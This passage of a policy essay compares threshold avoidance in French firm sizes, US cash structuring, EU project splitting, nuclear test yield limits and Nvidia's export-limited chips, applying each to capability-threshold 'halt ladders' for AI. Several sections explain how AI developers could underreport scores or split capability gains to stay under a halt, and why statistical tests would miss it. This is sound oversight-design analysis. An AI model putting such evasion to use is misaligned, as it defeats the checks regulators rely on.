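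The payroll evidence is more convincing about the cluster, most of which seems to consist of false declarations, than about the overall cost. Garicano and colleagues estimate that cost mainly from the lower line above 59, and they report similar estimates from payroll data. But their calculation assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and many evidently don't.

The difference between the two explanations matters for a halt ladder. A firm that really stays at 49 employees has complied, as has a chip maker that redesigns a processor to fit under an export limit, but a firm with 52 employees that declares 49 has evaded the rule. The two firms look the same on a tax return, and the researchers could tell them apart only because another agency had counted the same workers for a different purpose. A regulator that relies on the capability scores developers report has no such independent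 count, so it can't tell whether a developer stayed below a threshold or underreported.

### Too few AI models for the same test

The French sample included about 1,700 firms with 49 to 59 employees. There are far fewer leading AI models. Suppose twelve of them score close to a rung and, if nobody is avoiding it, each is equally likely to score above or below it. The chance that *k* or more score below is the number of ways to choose *k* or more of the twelve, divided by the 2¹² (4,096) possible outcomes.

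| Models close to the rung | Models below it | Chance of at least that many below without avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 12 | 9 | 7.3% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 30 | 0.1% |

Researchers often treat a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, at least ten of twelve models close to the rung would have to fall below it to count as evidence of avoidance. A developer with only four such models could never fail the test, even if it had deliberately kept all four below the rung.

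The test would also miss much real avoidance. If developers manipulated their results enough to put each model below the rung three times out of four, there would be only a 39 percent chance that ten or more of the twelve landed below it, so a regulator would usually find nothing.

Measurement error makes clustering below a threshold harder to detect. Garicano and colleagues simulated the French cluster with different amounts of error in the headcounts. The cluster was visible when the typical error was about 15 percent and almost invisible at 50 percent. In the example of a halt at 85, the error in test scores had a standard deviation of two points. If a developer gave every model a true score of exactly 84, about 31 percent of the official scores would still be above 85. Only about eight of twelve such models would score below 85, so the clustering test would clear the developer even though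 it had hit its target every time.

Developers could also be falsely accused, because the assumption that a result is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold rarely holds for AI. Models improve over time, so a cluster of scores in the low eighties may only reflect how far the technology has advanced. France has plenty of firms with 200 employees, so economists can estimate where the curve should run above the threshold. A halt that works leaves no models above 85, so researchers would have no data on that side. They might do better to study the lower thresholds, which developers may legally cross.

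A developer's successive models are not independent either. They often share data, staff and methods, so four scores below a rung may reflect one decision or one technical limit. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods detect bunching too often when someone's choices in one year are linked to those in the next. The methods detected bunching where there was none in simulations with household incomes, and overstated it in data on real charities. Checking many developers also makes it more likely that a chance pattern will look like bunching. If ten developers each had four models close to a rung, the chance that at least one would have all four below by luck is about 48 percent.

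One developer's record will therefore rarely prove avoidance. Measuring each model a second way would be more useful. If a model scores 84 on the test used for the halt condition, but models with similar results on closely related tests normally score 89, an investigator has grounds to ask how the developer trained and tested it. The gap isn't proof, since good tests can disagree, but this check requires only one model from the developer.

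### Deposits of less than $10,000

Owners can also avoid a threshold by splitting a firm. A French owner whose firm is about to reach 50 employees could divide it into two firms of 25. Some owners may have done this, since the break at 50 became weaker when Garicano and colleagues added together the subsidiaries of each business group. But they also found the break among independent firms, so splitting cannot explain all of it.

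American law on cash has to judge splitting by individuals, with no statistical pattern to draw on. In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court described the rule as requiring banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. A customer could avoid the report by dividing a large sum into smaller ones, which American lawyers call structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this an offence if the customer does it "for the purpose of evading" the report. A shopkeeper who deposits weekly takings of $9,000 every Friday has done nothing wrong, but someone who already has $90,000 and deposits it in ten weekly instalments to avoid a report has committed a crime, even though the bank's records may look identical.

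In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a person must know to be guilty. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno, Nevada, casino in October 1988, and the casino gave him a week to pay. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case summary for law students, also titled *Ratzlaf v. United States*, he came back with $100,000 in cash. An employee told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, and that banks had to do the same. He then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from local banks. He would have needed at least eleven to convert the whole $100,000.

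Ratzlaf's purpose was hardly in doubt, but the statute then punished only people who broke the rule "willfully", and he argued that he hadn't known structuring was illegal. Appeals courts had consistently rejected this defence until one accepted it in 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of a manual for prosecutors. The Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf by five votes to four, so prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and knew that getting around it was a crime.

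Congress responded by adding a separate penalty clause for structuring, without the word "willfully". The clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to "whoever violates this section" and allows up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the offender is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, but ignorance of the law is no longer a defence.

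Under a similar ban on splitting AI capability gains, a developer could not claim that it thought small releases were a lawful way around the rule. But its purpose would be harder to prove than Ratzlaf's was. He had a single debt, a bundle of cash and a warning from the casino, so it was clear what he had divided. A developer that already had a model at 84 and released weakened versions at 64, 68 and so on would be in much the same position. But a developer that trains each model after releasing the last never has a whole gain to divide. It can also give ordinary commercial reasons for frequent releases, often truthfully. A ban that depends on purpose would catch the first developer if investigators could find the stronger model, but would probably miss the second.

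### Projects cut into parts

European environmental law avoids this difficulty by looking at effects instead of motives. Since 1985, national authorities have had to assess any building or land-use project likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving it. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explains, the law lists some types of project as inherently risky. For other types, governments may examine projects one by one or set thresholds, such as a minimum size.

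Ireland exempted certain types of project below a given size from environmental assessment, and the European Commission took it to court. The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in September 1999 (*Commission v Ireland*, case C-392/96). It held that developers must not be able to avoid the law by splitting projects. It also objected that a threshold that ignores cumulative effects can exempt every project of a certain type, even when the projects together are likely to do significant harm.

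Deliberate splitting is a separate problem from the accumulation of independent small projects. If projects of less than 50 hectares are exempt, a company that wants to drain 90 hectares of bog can apply to drain 45 this year and 45 next year. But five neighbouring landowners acting independently could also drain 45 hectares each. None of them would have evaded anything, yet 225 hectares would be drained without an assessment. A ban like the American one could apply only to the company, while the European court's reasoning covers both situations because it is based on the projects' combined effects.

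Size may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to the environmental news site edie, the court criticised the Irish thresholds for ignoring the nature and location of a project, since a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. An overall capability score has a similar weakness, because a three-point rise might come from better spelling or from better advice on growing viruses.

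The court applied its rule against splitting projects again in 2008, in *Ecologistas en Acción* (case C-142/07), on works to Madrid's urban ring road. It held that the authorities could not avoid assessing the works by treating parts of a larger scheme as separate projects. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of the European court's rulings, puts splitting and cumulative effects under one heading.

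A rule that adds projects together needs a way to decide which ones belong together. If officials count only projects with the same owner, a company can split a project among several subsidiaries. If they count everything nearby, someone building a small road may be held responsible for a decade of other people's construction. Officials must also decide how far back to look. Ireland was still working on the details a quarter of a century after the 1999 judgment. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025) reviews the country's thresholds and its use of case-by-case examination.

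For AI, the way to count small steps together depends on what the trigger measures. If it measures computing power, officials have to decide which training runs to add up, and some AI laws already include later stages of training in the total. Capability scores are easier to handle because each new model's score already includes the earlier gains. If the trigger is based on the total gain since the last full test, the regulator doesn't need to prove that the developer planned to split the gains or decide which releases belong together.

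Comparing a new model with the last fully tested one requires accurate scores for both. If each score has a standard deviation of two points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Under a rule that requires a new full test after a measured gain of five points, a real gain of eight would fail to trigger the test about one time in seven. A developer whose model had not improved at all would sometimes have to pay for a full test, and would have good reason to dispute the measured gain.

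## Arguing over the measurement: the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The two countries spent much of the 1980s disputing readings close to that limit. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had measured the Soviet explosions directly, so the Americans had to infer their size from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away. American officials concluded that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, but a number of American seismologists replied that the officials had converted the readings wrongly.

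### A figure left blank

The two governments wanted a treaty ready for President Nixon's visit to Moscow in the summer of 1974. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations left the limit blank in the draft for Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to fill in. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, and van der Vink and Paine think Washington settled on 150 mainly because it would interfere least with American weapons programmes.

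The treaty text, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), is dated 3 July 1974 but prohibits tests above 150 kilotons only from 31 March 1976, so both sides could test larger weapons for almost two more years. The United States tested new warheads and bombs with two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of its Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these last tests had supplied the data for two missile warheads and a bomb.

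The treaty also left out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. A companion treaty, signed in May 1976, applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion and capped the combined yield of any group set off together at 1,500 kilotons. President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate that July, but it did not consent until September 1990. They entered into force on 11 December that year. In the meantime, the two governments promised to observe the limit, and between them carried out about 500 underground explosions.

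### From a seismogram to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. P waves arrive first, passing through the body of the Earth much as sound passes through air. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains how seismologists estimated an explosion's yield from these waves.

They first measured the largest swing of the ground in the opening seconds of the P wave, *A*, in nanometres, and the length of one cycle, *T*, in seconds. The magnitude was then

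*m* = log<sub>10</sub>(*A*/*T*) + *B*

where *B* allows for the distance between the explosion and the station. On this scale, a swing ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Because local rock makes some stations read high and others low, the seismologists corrected for each station and averaged the results.

The last step was to turn magnitude into kilotons, for which they needed explosions of known yield. The Americans had their own tests, mostly in Nevada, and some French ones in the Sahara. The government kept its formula secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published one for large tests in Nevada:

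log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons) = 1.25*m* − 4.95

A magnitude of 5.7 therefore means about 150 kilotons. An increase of only 0.1 raises the estimate by a third, to about 200 kilotons, so a small error in the magnitude matters a good deal.

The formula works for Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in a P wave. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. The same explosion therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield. The Americans had already seen this error in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

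Seismologists dealt with the difference by subtracting a correction, known as the bias, from Soviet magnitudes before using the formula. Most of the later argument was about how large this correction should be.

### Readings on either side of 150

Even with the right correction, readings scatter, and seismologists express the scatter as a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means that the true yield will lie between half and twice the reading in 95 cases out of 100. American officials usually quoted a factor of 2 for Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could reduce this to about 1.5 by combining several kinds of wave, and to 1.3 if they also calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.

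| Factor of uncertainty | Where 95 percent of readings fall for a test of exactly 150 kilotons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

The treaty permitted a test of exactly 150 kilotons, but about half of such tests would be measured as above the limit. If the measurements were uncertain by a factor of 2, a country that held 20 such tests would have a 92 percent chance of at least one measurement of 225 kilotons or more.

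An illegal test could also pass as a legal one. In early 1987 a Defense Department official, Robert Barker, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, "with 95 percent probability". The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. A 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less fewer than one time in 40, and three in a row would be about once in 64,000. Smaller violations are easier to miss: by the same arithmetic, a 180-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less about three times in ten.

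A government planning to cheat gains little from random scatter because it cannot know which way a reading will go. Its 300-kiloton test might be measured at 450. An error in the site correction is more serious because it moves every reading in the same direction. A correction that was too large would have made Soviet tests look smaller than they were, and the Soviets could have exploited it if they had known. The seismologists complained that the American correction was too small, which would make lawful tests look like violations and would not help a government hide a real one.

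### One or two slight breaches a year

The yield of a nuclear device is also hard to predict, so a government might aim for 145 kilotons and get 155. In the spring of 1974, Soviet negotiators suggested an understanding about such mistakes, and the two sides worked it out over the next two years. Under this understanding, which FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives in full, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. In a State Department record, Washington instructs its ambassador in the talks, Walter Stoessel, to confirm these points with the Soviets. The United States also warned that it would examine each breach to see whether it was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

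This tolerance covered mistakes by the country holding the test, but not errors by the country measuring it. A Soviet test that yielded 149 kilotons but measured 170 would comply with the limit and still look like a breach to Washington. The understanding also gave no figure for "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't ticket drivers for a radar reading of 58.7, the equivalent of a 160-kiloton test reading, but they do ticket drivers above 65. By that standard, it would take a reading of 180 or 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. A government could abuse the margin by risking one or two oversized tests and calling them accidents, so the office advised against setting a limit where slightly larger tests would be especially valuable.

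### The charge of "likely" violations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already treated Soviet violations as a fact.

The suspicion arose partly from a change in Soviet testing. Just after the limit took effect, the largest tests in Kazakhstan had magnitudes of about 5.8. Within a few years they had reached 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula shows how much the meaning of this rise depends on the correction:

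| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Yield at magnitude 5.8 (kilotons) | Yield at magnitude 6.2 (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 631 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 73 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 55 | 173 |

Whatever the correction, the later tests were about three times as large as the earlier ones. With a correction of 0.45, the early tests come out at about a third of the limit and the later ones only a little above it. Someone who assumed that the Soviets had tested up to the limit from the start would instead conclude that the later tests were far above it. The Soviets may simply have moved their largest tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an island site in the Arctic.

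According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, when the evidence already supported at least 0.4. They based the higher figure partly on Rayleigh waves, which give a separate estimate of yield because they travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave method gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did, and a correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Kazakhstan. The travel times of P waves also indicated a correction of 0.45.

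They also found some support outside seismology. American intelligence put the warheads on new Soviet missiles at 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 implied that five large tests before 1976 had yielded 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 implied 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument is weaker, because it assumes that the Soviets tested their warheads at full yield.

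Evernden and Marsh still put the largest Soviet tests after 1976 at about 175 kilotons on average. They suspected that the excess came from a remaining error in the formula or an effect of the local rock, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues, using their own magnitudes and calibration with a correction of 0.35, put the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of about 153. The averages from these two groups, both critics of the official method, differ by more than 20 kilotons, which is enough to change whether a test appears to exceed the limit.

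The overall pattern is better evidence than any single test. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose estimated yields might exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, they got estimates above the limit for about the same number. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected from a country observing the limit. Livermore's statisticians also concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with the treaty. Their judgement deserves particular weight because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union.

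### Each side's preferred method

The Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing. Its low estimate of the correction made the Soviets look like violators, and its uncertainty estimate, a factor of 2, made seismology look too crude to police a treaty. It wanted to use CORRTEX instead, a method in which technicians lower an electrical cable down a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The method required foreign technicians at the test site.

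Moscow, which was offering to stop testing altogether if Washington did the same, preferred seismic measurement. Unlike CORRTEX, that method could monitor a complete ban and did not require foreign crews at every large test.

American officials also tightened their standard of accuracy. In 1974 they considered a factor of 2 good enough, which is about 2.5 by the stricter definition used later. In the 1980s they asked for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismology to reach 1.3 as well once the site was calibrated.

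van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty to delay one. They were not neutral: van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Nor does a method that suits someone's position prove bad faith. The government chose its correction of 0.2 in 1977, when President Carter was seeking a complete ban, and it raised the figure several times over the following decade. *Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* also describes remote seismic methods as too inaccurate for effective verification. Still, by the mid-1980s each government was defending the method that fitted its policy, and neither could prove the other wrong without measurements from the Soviet site.

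The parties to a halt ladder could face the same difficulty. Someone has to convert a test score into a judgement about what an AI model can do, and researchers already disagree over how to interpret measures such as time horizons. It would be safer to agree on the conversion while every model is well below the rung, before anyone knows which formula will suit them.

### Calibration shots and a cable down a hole

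The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past or new tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its seismic readings. But this exchange was due only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the accuracy of the readings, so the data that would have improved them stayed secret. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the figures it received.

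Negotiations on better verification began in November 1987. A month later the two governments agreed to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's test sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the pact avoided a choice between methods by allowing both. The exchange of data followed in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect, when each country gave the other the yields of five earlier tests.

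In the Joint Verification Experiment that August and September, the Soviets sent a team to Nevada for a test called Kearsarge, and the Americans took their equipment to Kazakhstan for a Soviet test on 14 September. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, complained that the official results were still secret three years later. However, the *New York Times* had reported that the on-site instruments put the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons by the American measurement and 122 by the Soviet one. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated a similar yield of 118 kilotons from seismic readings at four stations up to 750 kilometres away. They used a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust and so mostly avoids the problem with Nevada's hot rock.

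One explosion can't establish how reliable a method is, but Sykes then checked his formula against Soviet yields published in 1989 for tests across the site. The formula matched them closely, even though he had derived it without them. By combining two kinds of wave, he could estimate the yield of tests above 10 kilotons with a precision of about 14 percent. He found that the largest underground explosion at the main Soviet site was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, before the treaty existed.

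Negotiators agreed on new protocols in June 1990. According to FAS, the protocol for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and, above 50 kilotons, on-site yield measurement with a cable, alongside seismic monitoring. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, so on-site measurement would begin at a third of the limit, well below the yields at which compliance could be in doubt. The weakness was that the country holding the test would declare its planned yield, but seismic stations could have exposed a test far larger than declared.

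The protocol came too late to settle much, because the last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

### Testing up to the limit

If Sykes and his colleagues were right, the largest Soviet tests of the 1980s clustered around 150 kilotons. The French firms that declared 49 employees formed a similar cluster, much of it apparently through false reports. The Soviet cluster has a simpler explanation, since weapons designers wanted large tests and the treaty allowed them up to 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that a country would use the whole allowance. A 149-kiloton test complied with the treaty, even if the designers had chosen that yield only because of the limit.

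Both countries could still learn a great deal from tests below the limit. A modern warhead has a small nuclear device, the primary, that sets off a larger one. Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1986 that testing the primary at a low yield gave reasonable assurance that the whole weapon would work. Both countries went on developing new warheads under the treaty. Anyone who hoped to prevent that had good reason to want a lower limit, such as the 75 kilotons the American arms control agency had first proposed. They had no grounds, however, for calling a test below 150 kilotons a violation.

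## Chips designed to fit under export limits

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, has twice built products to fall under a US limit on exports to China. It did so openly and published the specifications, so nobody has had to infer its motives from statistics or argue about the chips' measured performance. People disagree about whether the limits still served their purpose.

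The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces. In late August 2022 it sent notices to Nvidia and AMD, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia told investors that its notice covered the A100 (then its main AI chip), the forthcoming H100, and any later chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The bureau followed with a public rule on 7 October.

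### Two tests joined by "and"

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The performance score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore scores 4,800.

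The A100 only just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a 600 GB/s link. Nvidia had to lower only one of these figures to escape the rule. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the link cut to 400 GB/s. Nvidia said production had begun in its third quarter, which ended that October, so it had probably started work on the chip based on the August notice. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, and Nvidia said nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

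The H800 followed in March 2023. It was an H100 with its link bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s and its AI computing performance unchanged. The scores below come from applying the bureau's formula to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Computing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
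| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

In 2023, Nvidia did not need a licence to sell China a chip with more than three times the computing performance of the one that had prompted the export limit.

The link test had a sound technical basis. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a slow link leaves them waiting. But the time lost depends on how much of the work is communication. Suppose an H100 spends 90 percent of each training step computing and 10 percent exchanging data over its link. On an H800 the exchange takes 2.25 times as long, so the whole step takes 12.5 percent longer. If engineers can keep the chips computing while the data are in transit, they avoid most of that delay.

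### A leading model trained on H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained a model with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the export limits. This took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran without a break. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It reported results comparable to the leading American models of the time.

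V3 uses only a small part of its network, about 37 billion parameters, to process each piece of text. This saves computation but creates a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek's engineers limited each piece of text to four machines, scheduled the work so that computing and communication overlapped, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this traffic.

The export limit had also slowed the connection between chips in the same machine, where eight H800s exchanged data over Nvidia's link at about 160 GB/s in practice. The tighter bottleneck was the connection between machines, an ordinary high-speed network that carried 50 GB/s per chip. A typical H100 cluster would have had the same bottleneck.

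The limit may still have hurt DeepSeek. The 20 reserved units were 15 percent of each chip's processing units, although engineers with H100s might have reserved some too. Nobody has published a matching run on H100s, so the loss is unknown. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### Performance per square millimetre

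The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its first rule long before V3 appeared. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released that October, it said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the link test, so a data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its link speed. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800.

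With only the 4,800 threshold, a buyer could have replaced one powerful chip with several smaller ones that each scored below it. The bureau therefore added a second test, which covered data-centre chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. If Nvidia had split the design into four, each quarter would have scored 3,958 but kept the same density, so it would still have needed a licence. Nvidia would have had to split it into ten to get each piece under 1,600, and buyers would then have had to connect ten times as many chips.

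The bureau added a lower tier for chips just under these limits. It covered data-centre chips that scored from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the bureau before shipping these chips to China, and officials had 25 days to object.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which fitted under the lower tier as well. Its specifications appeared in the trade press in November 2023, about three weeks after the bureau released the rule. The H20 scores 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. Nvidia reached these figures by using a full-sized H100 chip with much of its processing capacity disabled. On a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have raised the density above 3.2. The density test therefore gave Nvidia a reason to use more silicon than the H20's computing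 required.

The following month Nvidia introduced a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a score of 4,707, just under the limit of 4,800 for gaming cards. Both products were so close to their limits that Nvidia had clearly designed them to fit.

### A slow processor with fast memory

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing performance, which makes it a poor chip for training. Matching the raw computation of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. But neither of the 2023 tests measured memory, and the H20 reads data from its memory faster than the H100 does.

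Memory speed matters when a model answers questions. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip must read every weight it will use from memory, and it performs only about two operations with each. A model with 40 billion weights of one byte each takes up 40 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read all the weights 100 times a second and produce 100 tokens per second for a single user. The computation uses less than 3 percent of the chip's computing capacity.

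A chip can serve several users each time it reads the model's weights from memory. This spreads the memory traffic across users, but each user still adds computation, so with enough users the H20's slow processor becomes the bottleneck.

| Users served at once | H100 (tokens per second, all users) | H20 (tokens per second, all users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 100 |
| 32 | 2,680 | 3,200 |
| 256 | 21,440 | 3,700 |

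These ideal figures leave out the memory each conversation uses. They show the H20 ahead of the H100 up to about 44 users and far behind after that. A company with many customers would still prefer H100s, but the H20 was a much better product than its score suggested.

The H20 also became more valuable after the bureau set the limits. Its specifications had not changed, but developers had found more ways to use fast memory to make models more capable. From late 2024, they released "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by generating long stretches of intermediate text. Training these models often involves generating many trial answers, so a chip that is good at running models can also help train them.

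### "The very next day"

At a defence forum in California on 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut line so that China could use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day."

The H20's specifications had been public for three weeks when she gave her speech. The government did not control the chip's export until 9 April 2025, 494 days later and under a different president.

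| Chip | Public from | Controlled in | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |

The government could legally have acted sooner, because it can impose a licence requirement on a company simply by notifying it, as it did in August 2022. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week of its release officials told Nvidia that the requirement for its data-centre chips applied immediately. They also imposed the H20 requirement by notice. Raimondo could have kept her promise almost literally if the government had chosen to act that quickly.

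She may not have thought the H20 was the kind of chip she had described. Nine days after the speech, she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones, which would let China train frontier models. By that standard the H20 was acceptable. Officials saw that memory mattered. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but it still allowed exports of the H20, which has 96 gigabytes built in.

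The April 2025 notice addressed the features that the score had missed. According to Nvidia's filing, the notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

In practice, the restriction was a ban for about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licences. The government granted some in August, when officials also said they expected it to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

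### Did the redesigns defeat the rules?

Critics of the redesigns can cite the bureau's finding that uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training. Each new version also gave Chinese developers months to buy chips that the next rule would prohibit, and they kept the chips they bought. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on H800s, appeared 14 months after the bureau restricted that chip.

Defenders reply that Nvidia complied with the law. The bureau had chosen narrow limits to avoid interfering unduly with ordinary trade, and a company can't be expected to obey a limit that the government hasn't set. Chinese buyers also got worse chips than their American competitors, and compensated with extra engineering work or larger numbers of chips.

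The critics are mostly right about the H800. The rule was meant to hold back advanced computing, but Nvidia could comply by giving up some link speed without reducing the chip's computing performance. The defenders have a better case on the H20. The 2023 rule was aimed chiefly at training, and the H20 was much worse for training. The chip undermined the policy mainly because the rule set no limit on performance in running models, a use that later became more important. Nvidia complied both times, so tougher enforcement would not have stopped either chip.

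### A limit that leaves no room for a special chip

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing performance as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its performance score is 6.7 times that of the H20, and its memory bandwidth is 20 percent higher.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. This time the government had fitted the limit to existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, scores about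 20,900.

The new terms also made it hard to design a chip to fit under the limit. A chip had to be already on sale in the United States when the rule was published, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China therefore could not have been shipped there at all. Exporters had to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples before shipment, whereas in 2022 the bureau had relied on the highest figures in the manufacturer's brochure.

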